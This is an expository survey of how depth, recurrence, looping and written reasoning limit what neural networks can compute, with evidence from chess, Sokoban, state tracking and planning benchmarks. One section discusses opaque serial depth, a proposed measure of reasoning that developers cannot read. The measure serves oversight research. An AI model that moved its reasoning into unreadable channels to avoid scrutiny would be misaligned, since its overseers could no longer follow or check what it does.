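| same source as the training problems | 0.067 | 0.053 |
| MATH 500 (easier mathematics) | 0.131 | 0.080 |
| AIME 2024 (harder mathematics) | 0.052 | 0.025 |
| GPQA (science) | 0.058 | 0.030 |

Reasoning helped most on problems unlike those in training. It also made the model better at choosing the most promising of several next steps. With eight candidates, the reasoning model picked the best one 33% of the time, compared with 20% for the one-pass model and 12.5% for guessing.

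The gains in the final trained models were smaller. Across six mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy was 51.9% with the reasoning value model, 50.4% with a one-pass value model and 50.2% with GRPO, a popular method that uses no value model. Most of the improvement over the one-pass value model came from two benchmarks, and GRPO did slightly better on AIME 2025. Each round of training with the reasoning value model required about 2.1 times the resources of a round with a standard one-pass one.

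Shan and colleagues also varied the size of the value models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The error of the one-pass models hardly changed, while that of the reasoning models fell steadily. The one-pass models' lack of sequential steps could explain this, but so could other differences. The reasoning models did more total computation and kept their pretrained output layer, which was replaced in the one-pass models. They were also given the writer's average success, although removing this information only raised the error from 0.051 to 0.058. Replacing the written reasoning with filler tokens of the same length would help show how much of the gain comes from sequential computation.

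## What recurrence and extra depth add

A network can also take more steps in sequence without writing any text, either by running the same layers several times or by carrying its internal vectors from one input to the next. These methods can pass on far more information per step than a chain of thought, but in a form that people cannot read. A token from a vocabulary of 130,000 holds at most about 17 bits, whereas a large network's vectors can hold tens of thousands of bits at each position.

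### Repeating layers

A looped transformer repeats a block of layers more times on longer inputs, and runs some other layers once before and after the block. Its depth grows with input length while the number of weights stays the same, so the limit on fixed-depth networks does not apply to it.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that about log₂ n repetitions are enough to decide whether a graph of n points has a path from one given point to another. The network tries every point as a midpoint, like the circuit that plans in listed processes without randomness, but it stores only one bit for each pair of points. The bit is 1 if the network has found a path from the first point to the second. At the start, only directly linked pairs and each point paired with itself have a 1. Each repetition doubles the maximum length of the paths covered.

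Suppose eight points lie along a one-way street, 1 → 2 → … → 8. In 28 pairs of points, the first leads to the second.

| Repetitions | Longest path covered | Farthest point found from 1 | Pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 link | 2 | 7 |
| 1 | 2 links | 3 | 13 |
| 2 | 4 links | 5 | 22 |
| 3 | 8 links | 8 | 28 |

In the third repetition, the network finds the path from 1 to 8 by joining the paths from 1 to 5 and from 5 to 8, which it found in earlier repetitions. Following the street one link at a time would take seven steps.

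The construction needs 18 + 2 · ⌈log₂ n⌉ layers, which is 24 for eight points and 32 for 128 points. It also needs n³ filler tokens, one for every combination of two endpoints and a midpoint, so input length would limit this method long before depth did. For 128 points, it needs about 2.1 million filler tokens, roughly eight times the 256,000 that Kolaitis and Sengupta give as a real model's maximum input.

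Deciding whether a path exists in a directed graph is NL-complete. If TC0 and NL differ, a chain of thought with only about log n tokens cannot solve this problem, because a shallow circuit can check every possible chain of that length. The same argument does not extend to the loop, which passes on n² bits at each iteration, because those bits have too many possible values for a shallow circuit to check them all.

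Merrill and Sabharwal's looped transformer needs 8 · ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 9 layers to follow the cup game with one set of weights for every length. This is about twice the number needed if every layer can have its own weights. The networks they trained on permutations were transformers without repeated layers, so those experiments show that depth helps but not that training can find a looped solution.

Repeating a transformer's layers more times lets it solve harder problems. Svete and colleagues proved that if a transformer has polynomially many filler tokens and enough precision, repeating its layers (log n)ᵈ times lets it solve exactly the problems that threshold circuits of depth about (log n)ᵈ can solve. Liu and colleagues call a problem parallel if such circuits can solve it for some value of d. If some problems in P are inherently serial, then repeating the layers (log n)ᵈ times, for any fixed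 d, is not enough to act optimally in every listed decision process with chance.

### Recurrence along the input

A classical recurrent neural network reads its input one token at a time and updates a memory vector h:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ),

where xₜ is the latest token and f is a nonlinear function. In the cup game, h can consist of five numbers, with a 1 for the ball's place and a 0 for each of the others. The function f only has to look up where the latest rearrangement sends the ball. A single recurrent layer can track any process with a fixed number of states this way, as Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, explain.

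The disadvantage is that the network cannot process the thousandth token until it has processed the other 999, which makes training on long texts slow. State-space models avoid this by making the update linear:

hₜ = Aₜ · hₜ₋₁ + Bₜ · xₜ,

where Aₜ and Bₜ are matrices. Matrix multiplication is associative, so a computer can combine neighbouring updates in pairs, just as it can combine neighbouring rearrangements of the cups.

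Two well-known designs restrict Aₜ further. S4 uses the same matrix at every step. Mamba's matrix depends on the token but is diagonal, so it multiplies each number in h by a separate factor. Merrill and colleagues prove that both designs lie in TC0. Mamba's factors have the same product in any order, while the result of the cup game depends on the order of the rearrangements. If TC0 and NC1 differ, neither design can play the five-cup game perfectly with a fixed number of layers, even though both update a memory after every token.

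The same limit applies to following a chess game from a list of moves if each move gives only the starting square and the target square. A short sequence of moves can swap two pieces and leave everything else in place, so a game can encode any list of permutations of five pieces. Working out the final position is therefore NC1-complete (ignoring the rule that repeated positions lead to a draw). The task may be easier if the notation also names the piece that moves.

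Merrill and colleagues also trained networks to multiply even permutations. One recurrent layer was enough at every length they tested, and so was one linear layer with unrestricted Aₜ. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the lists grew. They also needed more layers on the control group that combines even permutations of four objects with addition modulo 5, which a shallow circuit can handle, so the theorem explains only part of their difficulty.

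### Linear updates that can swap

An unrestricted matrix for every token would be expensive in a large model. DeltaNet, a design that several recent language models build on, uses a cheaper matrix:

A = I − β · k · kᵀ,

where I is the matrix that changes nothing, k is a vector of length 1, and β is a number. Both k and β depend on the token. As *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) explains, this matrix multiplies the part of the memory that points along k by 1 − β and leaves the rest alone. If β lies between 0 and 1, the update can only shrink that part. If β is 2, the update reverses it. With k = (1, −1)/√2 and β = 2, for example,

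A · (a, b) = (b, a),

so one update swaps two stored numbers.

The two-cup game only requires tracking whether the number of swaps is odd or even. A linear network with a fixed number of bits cannot do this if all the factors by which it can scale its memory are positive, according to a result that *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) reviews. Any rearrangement of five cups takes at most four swaps, so a few updates per token, each making one swap, are enough for the five-cup game. DeltaProduct makes several updates per token. *Complex KDA* (2026) describes another extension, which lets the memory rotate as well as reflect, so that one layer can do modular addition.

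Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, worked out how much computing power each design gains and how much parallelism it loses. One of the classes they use, PNC1, lies between NC1 and L. It contains the problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve by adding, subtracting and multiplying whole numbers and then checking whether the result is positive. The last column of the table gives the approximate depth of a circuit of two-input gates for a million tokens, ignoring constant factors.

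| Network | Hardest problems it can solve | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| transformer, S4, Mamba | within TC0 | 20 |
| PD-SSM (moves stored numbers around and rescales them) | NC1-complete | 20 |
| DeltaNet, RWKV-7 | PNC1-complete | 60 |
| nonlinear recurrent, about log n bits | L-complete | 400 |
| nonlinear recurrent, polynomially many bits | P-complete | more than any power of log n, if P contains inherently serial problems |

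DeltaNet can thus track any finite-state process and is still almost as easy to run in parallel as a transformer. Nonlinear networks can do more, but only by giving up much of that parallelism. The figure of 400 comes from the best known method for problems in L, and nobody has proved that a shallower one is impossible.

Merrill and colleagues tested the difference by training networks to follow a path through a graph whose links arrive in order, an L-complete problem. All the networks did well on graphs of up to 100 points, the largest size in training. On graphs of up to 300 points, only the nonlinear network remained almost perfect. In a second task, multiplying a list of 3-by-3 matrices, DeltaNet and RWKV-7 also did well, but the transformer and Mamba did not.

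Linear networks do not always learn what they can represent. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) trained several of the newer designs on lists of 128 permutations and tested them on lists of 512. With permutations of five objects, every design had low accuracy. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) cites experiments in which some state-space models often failed to generalize to longer lists even with three objects.

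A fixed-size memory also cannot store every detail of a long text, whereas attention can look up any earlier token. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes this limit as a tradeoff for better state tracking. Developers therefore combine recurrent and attention layers. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) reports that such a mixture is more powerful than either kind of layer alone, both in theory and in practice.

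### Agents that cannot see the whole state

If part of the state is hidden, two situations can look identical to an agent but require different actions. The best action then depends on what the history implies about the hidden part. When nothing is random, the agent may be able to work out the exact state. Otherwise, it needs the probability of each possible state. A recurrent agent can update this information after every observation, whereas a transformer must derive it from the whole history in a fixed number of layers.

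*Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs* shows how to turn any regular language into a decision problem of this kind. The agent sees the symbols of a string one at a time, followed by an end marker, then chooses "accept" or "reject" and earns a reward only if the choice is right. The hidden state is the state of the machine that recognizes the language, so the agent can act optimally only by recognizing the language. If the language is NC1-complete and TC0 and NC1 differ, then for any fixed depth and any polynomial limit on width, there is a horizon at which no transformer with about log n bits of precision acts optimally.

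Another theorem in the paper holds without any conjecture or limit on precision. In a transformer with softmax attention, changing one earlier symbol in an input of length n changes the final vector by an amount at most proportional to 1/n. But in the two-cup game, one extra swap reverses the right answer. If the agent's action probabilities change smoothly with the final vector, the agent must become unreliable as the game gets longer. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action can avoid this problem because a tiny difference in score can change its choice.

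The paper also reports tests of agents that controlled simulated robots and saw either only positions or only velocities. The average score (higher is better) was 39 for a transformer, 75 for an LSTM (a classical nonlinear recurrent network) and 88 for an LRU (a linear one). The scores were close when the agents could see everything, so the transformer's problem was with the hidden information.

The LRU's advantage does not confirm the circuit theory, because the LRU applies the same matrix at every step, and the 2024 theorem by Merrill and colleagues therefore places it in TC0 along with the transformer. The advantage must come from how easily the LRU learns these tasks. The paper also found no existing decision problem with discrete states that corresponds to an NC1-complete language. On tasks that only require remembering an early clue, the transformer and the LRU did about equally well,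 and both beat the LSTM.

### Using the world as memory

An agent without internal memory can store information in its surroundings. Suppose the cup player puts a coin in front of the cup that hides the ball. After each rearrangement, the player looks at the coin, works out where the ball has gone and moves the coin there. The coin records the ball's position, as the latest step in a chain of thought would, so a shallow policy can follow the ball however long the game lasts.

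A richer environment lets an agent compute more. If the agent can move along a row of cells and rewrite their symbols, it can act as the head of a Turing machine. It can then solve any problem in P in polynomially many moves, even though it takes almost no time to choose each move.

As in the circuit-value process, this helps only if the agent does not have to commit first. If every move carries a penalty, the agent must also weigh the benefit of working out a better plan against the penalties for the extra moves.

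### Thinking time in Sokoban

In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a recurrent network to play Sokoban. The network runs its three layers three times per move, which gives nine layers in sequence, and it keeps its memory between moves. By the twentieth move, information can have passed through 180 layers.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained the same design on 900,000 four-box levels. They then showed the network the starting position several times before letting it move. Six of these thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, and more than 16 reduced the gain slightly. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports the same improvement, but from showing the starting position ten times.

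Thinking time helped most on levels with long solutions. It also helped on levels where placing the first box too soon could block the others. On those levels, the agent without thinking time pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent had learned to walk in circles before some irreversible moves, at least partly to gain time for more computation. Its plan changed 60% faster while it was circling than at other times. When they trained an agent that could also wait, at a slightly smaller penalty than moving, it replaced some of the circling with waiting, but the total number of steps it spent on circling and waiting stayed the same.

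To read the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues trained linear models called probes on the network's memory. For each square, a probe predicted the direction in which a box would next leave it. These predictions were over 90% accurate up to 50 steps ahead. Changing the memory so that the probe predicted a different direction changed the agent's action to match in 49% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three other directions and counted a success in any of them, provided it did not cause an obvious deadlock. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* later found individual parts of the memory that directly represent moves in each direction.

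The agent clearly forms a plan and improves it, but it may not search as a chess program does. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that it stores several complete plans at once and compares their values. They conclude that it does not, but with low confidence, because the network could be searching in a way their probes did not detect.

Six thinking steps add a constant 54 layers. To solve ever larger levels, the agent would need a number of thinking steps that grows with the level's size. As with a chain of thought, even polynomially many steps would not always be enough if P and PSPACE differ.

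### Small networks for mazes and Sudoku

Researchers have also trained small networks to solve puzzles by repeatedly revising an answer. In 2025, Guan Wang and colleagues introduced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which has 27 million parameters and two recurrent parts that update at different speeds. After training on about 1,000 puzzles of each kind, it solved 55% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles and about 75% of large mazes. A transformer of similar size that answered in one pass solved none.

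Later that year, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau replaced the two parts with a single two-layer network that runs many times on each puzzle. This raised accuracy to about 87% on Sudoku and 85% on mazes. The improvement shows that the network did not need two parts, and that repeating a few layers can work better than adding more. But each type of puzzle has a fixed size, so these results do not show how the number of repetitions must grow on larger grids.

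### Measuring depth that leaves no text

If a network can take many steps in sequence without producing readable output, its developers may not be able to follow its reasoning. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose measuring this unreadable computation by its opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of operations between two steps that people can read, such as tokens of text. Each operation may combine at most two numbers, so adding n numbers adds log₂ n to the depth.

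For Google's Gemma 3 models, they calculated depths of at most 4,490 for the smallest version and 11,662 for the largest. These are upper bounds, because someone might find a shallower circuit that computes the same function. The design of the network affects how the bound grows:

| Design | Opaque serial depth is roughly proportional to |
|---|---|
| ordinary transformer that writes text | layers |
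| recurrent layers | layers + tokens |
| vectors fed back instead of text | layers × reasoning steps |
| unreadable memory kept between conversations | no fixed limit |

The second row overstates the depth of linear recurrent networks, because a computer can combine their updates in pairs.

A model's calculated depth can also depend on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, for example, produces a block of text by revising all its tokens together in up to 48 rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that its depth is 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model if people can read the intermediate versions. If they cannot, the depth is roughly 48 times as great in the worst case, although the model usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds.

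Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a stricter rule, under which tokens count as readable if the model first learned them by imitating text or other material that people understand, and if no later change turns them into a code for something else. Developers can apply this rule before training begins. But it counts a chain of thought as readable even if ordinary training has made it incomprehensible, so a low opaque serial depth does not guarantee that anyone can follow the reasoning.

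For an ordinary transformer with L layers, vectors of width d and an input of S tokens, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

depth ≈ L · (4 · ⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17).

A network with 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and an input of 131,072 tokens has a depth of about 6,900. If it fed its vectors back in for 1,000 steps without writing text, its depth would be about 6.9 million. Among open-weight models with a readable chain of thought, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000.

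Some press reports suggest that OpenAI's Astra may be a looped transformer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said only that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The effect of doubling a network's depth would depend on the task. By the rule Merrill and Sabharwal measured for permutations, going from 24 layers to 48 would increase the number of rearrangements a network can handle from about 313 to about 10,000. On a task that allows no shortcut, it would only double the number of steps the network can handle.

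## How trained one-pass agents play and plan

No theorem limits how well a shallow network can play chess on the ordinary 8×8 board, so only experiments can show how good such networks are. Since 2024, networks that choose moves without search have beaten nearly all human players in fast online games, but they still lose to the best programs that search.

### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, used Stockfish 16, one of the strongest chess programs, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position from 10 million games on the website Lichess. A single copy of Stockfish would take 24 years to produce these estimates, which number about 15 billion. Their largest transformer, with 270 million parameters, learned to predict them. To play, it scores each legal move in a separate forward pass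 and picks the move with the highest score. The passes are independent and can run in parallel, so choosing a move requires barely more depth than one pass.

The table compares it with AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, which learned by playing against themselves. Elo ratings measure playing strength, and a 100-point lead predicts a score of about 64%.

| Player | Elo without search | Elo with search | Puzzles without search | Puzzles with search |
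|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 2,470 | 56.1% | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,858 | 88.6% | 99.6% |
| 270M transformer | 2,299 | – | 95.4% | – |
| Stockfish 16 | – | 2,711 | – | 99.8% |

Search added 566 points to Leela's rating without any change to its network. A player with that lead should score about 96% against the lower-rated player. The transformer came close to Stockfish on puzzles, which require a whole sequence of correct moves. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in its training data, so it cannot have memorized most of the answers.

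The transformer's rating on Lichess was 2,895 against humans but 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the ratings differ because humans resign in lost positions where programs play on, and because programs punish tactical mistakes more severely. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid the label "grandmaster" for such networks because their ratings come from fast online games and matches between programs, not from slow tournament games.

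Newer networks do as well with much less computation. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) trained a transformer on games Leela played against itself using search. The transformer chooses a move in a single pass. It reached a rating of 2,374 in a tournament where the 270M transformer had 2,299, and it used about one fifty-sixth as much computation per move. When it instead evaluated the position after each legal move, its rating rose to 2,466.

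A good network without search can also beat a weaker one with search. *CHSM8* (2026) reports that the network ChessLFM gained about 310 points from searching three moves deep, which took 30 times as long. Three other networks, each using one pass per move, matched or beat ChessLFM with search in direct games.

### Depth compared with width, data and input

Larger chess networks play better, but a network can be larger because it is wider or deeper. Ruoss and colleagues' three main networks help separate the effects of width and depth.

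| Parameters | Layers | Width | Elo | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million | 8 | 256 | 2,025 | 88.9% |
| 136 million | 8 | 1,024 | 2,259 | 94.5% |
| 270 million | 16 | 1,024 | 2,299 | 95.4% |

Making the network four times as wide added 234 rating points, while doubling its depth added only 40. *CHSM8* gives the 8-layer network of width 1,024 a rating of 2,584, higher than the 16-layer network's 2,505.

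Ruoss and colleagues also varied the depth of small networks while keeping the number of parameters fixed, so the deeper networks were narrower. The networks solved 54.7% of puzzles with 2 layers, 40.5% with 4, 79.5% with 8, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. The share solved nearly doubled from 4 layers to 8 and changed little with further layers. The odd drop from 2 layers to 4 suggests that width or the details of training also affected the results.

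The format of the input matters too. The 270M transformer reads the board as a row of symbols, so squares that are next to each other on the board may be far apart in the row. Each layer of Chessformer uses the whole position to adjust how much each square attends to every other, for example by favouring squares a rook's move away. In networks with about 4 million parameters each, this added 83 Elo points over a standard position encoding, though part of the gain could come from the extra computation in each layer.

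Some failures are not caused by limited depth. A chess game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but the 270M transformer's input contains only the current position, so it cannot detect repetitions. It also sometimes fails to make progress in winning positions. Its training data gave every forced mate a 100% chance of winning, so it was not trained to prefer a mate in three to a mate in five. Ruoss and colleagues had to add special rules for both cases, one of which uses Stockfish.

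Training data probably explains another failure. In Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that the 270M transformer's play drops from a rating of about 2,750 to closer to amateur level in this version. The pieces move the same way and the network has the same number of layers, but many positions are unlike any in its training data. *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers* also found a chess transformer weaker than programs with explicit search, though the gap was smaller in games against humans.

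### Longer forced mates

Keeping the network fixed and making the problem longer tests depth more directly. Miłosz and colleagues tested the Chessformer network on forced mates of one to five moves, where it had to choose a correct move at every turn. The last column gives an estimate of its first-move accuracy, calculated by dividing each result by the result for mates one move shorter. This assumes that after a correct first move, the rest of the puzzle is as hard as a typical shorter one.

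| Moves to mate | Whole solution correct | First move correct (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 83.3% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 75.2% |

Longer solutions give more chances for a mistake, but the first move also seems to get harder to find. This would be expected if the network ran out of sequential steps. However, longer mates also involve more possible lines of play and are probably rarer in the training games.

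Miłosz and colleagues trained the same network further by having it play itself without search, which raised its accuracy on mates in four from 77% to 81%. The number of layers stayed the same, so at least some of the original failures came from the network's weights rather than its depth. In 71% of the original network's failures on puzzles, the correct move was its second choice.

Further training on puzzles alone had a larger effect. Accuracy on a set of especially hard puzzles rose from 60% to 68%, but the network became a weaker player overall, and its Elo rating fell by about 258 points. The same layers could therefore support better tactics than they did with the original weights.

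Varying both the number of layers and the length of the mate would separate the explanations better. If sequential steps are the limit, extra layers should help with mates in five much more than with mates in two. If the main problem is too little training on long mates, more examples of them should help even without extra layers. Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers but reported only overall accuracy, while Miłosz and colleagues varied the length of the mate but kept the number of layers fixed.

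### Look-ahead inside the Leela network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that a 15-layer Leela network chooses moves partly by working out what happens next, not only by recognizing familiar patterns. They chose 22,500 puzzles that this network solved but a weaker one did not, since these were the most likely to need look-ahead.

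In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White gives checkmate on the third half-move by moving a rook to h4. The network has a vector for each square, so Jenner and colleagues could test whether the vector for h4 affects the choice of the first move. They ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered position, then copied the vector for one square from the second run into the first. If this changes the chosen move, the network must have been using information in the original vector.

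Replacing the vector for the third half-move's destination in layer 10 reduced the odds of the correct first move by an average factor of about 6.6, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the first move's destination, the most influential square had a much smaller effect, equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head that often carries information from the third half-move's destination back to the first move's destination. Removing this connection lowered the odds of the correct move by a factor of more than 4.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A simple probe trained on the network's vectors predicted the third half-move with 92% accuracy. The other two experiments show that the network uses this information, whereas the probe shows only that it is present.

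*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh half-moves. The same attention head mattered for these later moves. The probe's accuracy fell with distance and was low for the seventh half-move, which seems to be near the network's limit. The effects were stronger in puzzles with some patterns of captures than in others. In puzzles with two good lines of play, disrupting the squares for one line often made the network choose the other, so it does not follow only one line.

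A mate in four ends on the seventh half-move. The Chessformer network that Miłosz and colleagues tested also has 15 layers, yet it solved 58% of mates in five, which end on the ninth. Any limit on look-ahead therefore does not sharply limit which mates a network can find, perhaps because the network can recognize a promising attack without following it to the end. Fifteen layers spread over seven half-moves is about two layers per half-move, so depth could limit look-ahead. Repeating Cruz's tests on networks with different numbers of layers would help settle whether it does.

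The network also processes different moves in parallel. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, broke down the computation of a 15-layer Leela network into simpler components called features. They identified the 100 features that most affected each of the network's two top-ranked moves. On average, only 7% of the features in the two sets combined appeared in both.

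Lin and colleagues also examined a position where the network missed a mate in one. It gave the winning queen move a probability of 29% and a pawn move 36%. When they removed one of White's own pawns, which had no part in the mate, the probability of the winning move rose to 92%. Turning off a feature that detected this pawn had nearly the same effect. They conclude that the network gave too much weight to defence. A mate in one requires almost no look-ahead, so the network would not have needed more layers to find it.

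*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) found that learned preferences can also suppress a good move in longer puzzles, so a wrong move does not by itself show that a network failed to look ahead.

### Language models with and without written reasoning

Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues introduced PlanBench in 2022 to test how well language models write plans for Blocksworld and other domains. In 2024, the best conventional language model they tested solved about 63% of Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. OpenAI's o1-preview, which writes a chain of thought before it answers, solved about 98%. This difference fits the theory, although o1-preview was also trained differently.

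Valmeekam and colleagues then replaced the names of the actions and relations with misleading words. The conventional models' accuracy fell below 5%, and o1-preview's fell to about 53%. The problems needed exactly as many moves as before, so a lack of depth doesn't explain the drop well. o1-preview also did worse on longer problems, solving about 24% of those with 6 to 20 blocks and plans of at least 20 steps.

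These results are now out of date. In November 2025, Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp tested newer reasoning models on domains from a 2023 planning competition. GPT-5 solved about as many problems as LAMA, a well-known search-based planner. Renaming still lowered the models' scores, but by less than in earlier tests.

Ryan Greenblatt measured what models can do without written reasoning by giving them mathematics problems and requiring an immediate answer. In December 2025, Greenblatt estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could solve half of the problems that take a person about 3.5 minutes. This time had doubled roughly every nine months and would reach nearly nine minutes by the end of 2026 if the trend continued.

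The minutes a person spends on a problem do not translate directly into sequential steps, because the person may spend most of them on arithmetic that a network can do in parallel, or on recalling a method that the network already knows. The trend is also a poor measure of depth because newer models differ in training and width as well as in number of layers. A better test would use problems with a known number of dependent steps and compare models that differ only in depth, as Merrill and Sabharwal did with permutations.

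Being able to take more steps does not guarantee good play either. In April 2026, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reported that no known language model had reached competition level at chess through written reasoning, and named OpenAI's o3 as the best reasoning model at the game. A reasoning model can run far more layers in sequence than the 270M transformer, but it has had much less training on chess. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* found that search significantly improved language models' play at chess, Connect Four and Hex. In one version, the model guided a separate search program, and in the other it learned to write out the search tree itself.

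### A proposed limit on the length of plans

Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, proposes a formula for how long a plan a transformer can reliably produce. For a network with L layers and width d, and a problem with s states and a actions, the longest plan is at most proportional to

L² · log d / (log s + log a).

Guo gives a limit of 89 steps for a 32-layer network of width 4,096 on Blocksworld with four blocks. The longest plans observed had 1.4 to 1.8 steps, about one-fiftieth of that limit.

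The figure of 89 is hard to interpret because the formula does not specify the constant of proportionality. If the constant were 1, the limit would be about 1,260 steps. More importantly, no four-block problem needs anywhere near 89 steps, since putting the blocks on the table and then building the goal takes at most six. The limit therefore cannot explain why the models failed on these problems.

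Guo attributes the gap to five factors, including training data and how the input is split into tokens. By Guo's figures, these factors reduce the limit from 89 to about 31, which still leaves a gap of about a factor of 17. Guo says this reduction explains roughly half the gap on a logarithmic scale, but it explains only about a quarter.

Guo also argues that a transformer's accuracy collapses beyond a certain reasoning depth, and that no amount of training can change this. Across twelve models, the estimated depth ranged from 19 to 30. Four models with the same number of layers and width but different training data all had an estimated depth of 27 on addition, which is some evidence that architecture matters. However, the addition problems had 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 digits, so the estimate of 27 depends on interpolating between the results for 16 and 32 digits.

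Guo's definition of reasoning depth is also a problem, because it multiplies the number of generated tokens by the number of layers. A 32-layer model that writes a single token would already exceed the limit of 27.

The proof also assumes that a task with more steps requires the model to carry more information, but the cup game requires the same amount however long it lasts. With a chain of thought, He and colleagues' networks handled 128 permutations without error, so a fixed limit of about 30 steps cannot apply to chains of thought in general.

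### Planning problems larger than those in training

A planner that has learned a general method should solve larger problems than those it was trained on. Fritzsche, Gestrin and Seipp (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Transformer Training for Automated Planning*, tested this in Blocksworld, Gripper, Logistics and Visitall, where an agent must visit every cell of a grid. They started with PlanGPT, a transformer with 117 million parameters that reads a problem and writes a plan. PlanGPT solved some problems of familiar sizes but almost none of the larger ones.

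Part of the difficulty comes from the input. The names of objects in a planning problem are arbitrary, so a problem with eight blocks and eight available names has 40,320 equivalent versions. The facts describing the problem can also appear in any order. PlanGPT has to learn that neither the names nor the order matters. It also learns a separate vector for each position in the text, so it has no trained vector for positions beyond the longest training example, and adding layers would not provide one.

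Fritzsche and colleagues removed the dependence on the order of the facts and trained networks to process renamed versions of a problem in the same way. Their plan-writing network had only 16 million parameters, but it outperformed PlanGPT on larger problems in the three domains other than Logistics. Its best results there were 13%, 64% and 79%, while PlanGPT never exceeded 2%.

The two highest scores came from a method that carries out each action as soon as the network chooses it, then gives the network the new state. When the network instead had to continue the plan from the original state, with only impossible actions ruled out, it solved 15% of the larger problems in each of these two domains. As in the circuit-value process, receiving the updated state saves the network from working out the effects of its earlier actions. But in the domain where the best score was 13%, the method reduced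 the score to zero.

No network solved any of the larger Logistics problems. Limited depth is a plausible explanation, because Mao and colleagues' relational networks needed more layers for large problems in a simplified version of Logistics. But Fritzsche and colleagues' plan-writing network had not learned the domain well even at familiar sizes, where it solved at most 26% of problems, compared with 44% for the much larger PlanGPT. Fritzsche and colleagues suggest that their network had too few parameters.

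Because this network uses the same weights in every layer, one could train versions that repeat the layer more times on larger problems. If these versions solved larger Logistics problems while wider networks of the original depth did not, that would be good evidence that the original network had too few layers.

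## Disagreement between a policy and its own look-ahead

A chess network that overlooks a forced mate is worse at winning than it could be, but its behavior may still be coherent. Behavior is coherent if it maximizes the expected value of a single utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. The network may be optimal for a utility function that rewards something other than winning.

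### Every policy is optimal for some reward

If every action in every state has the same reward, every policy is optimal. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterizes all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal, and these always include a constant reward. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) gives a less trivial example, in which utility is 1 whenever the agent takes the action its policy prescribes and 0 otherwise, so even a robot that only twitches maximizes a utility function.

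When the policy is a fixed-depth network, a shallow circuit can compute Shah's reward by running the network and comparing its output with the action taken. A limit on depth therefore cannot make the policy incoherent unless we restrict which rewards count.

Wentworth (2024), in *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, considers an agent whose utility depends only on the final outcome. If the agent trades a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza and a pizza for a cookie, although it could have kept what it had each time, its choices are optimal only if all three items are worth the same. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) proves a general version for processes without chance or hidden information. It shows that a policy is optimal only for a constant utility exactly when conflicting choices of this kind link all the possible final states.

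Even this restriction is too weak for the 3-SAT process, where the player sees a logical formula and either gives up or sets the variables to try to make it true. The formula never changes during an episode, so a utility function could assign giving up a different value for each formula and fit any pattern of first choices. A stricter rule allows utility to depend only on whether the player succeeds, fails or gives up.

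| What the policy does | Utilities for which it is optimal |
|---|---|
| always gives up | giving up is worth at least as much as success or failure |
| succeeds with some formulas, gives up on other solvable ones and never fails | giving up and success are worth the same, and failure is worth no more |
| always tries, and fails with some solvable formulas | success and failure are worth the same, and giving up is worth no more |
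| succeeds with some formulas, gives up on other solvable ones and fails with others | all three are worth the same |

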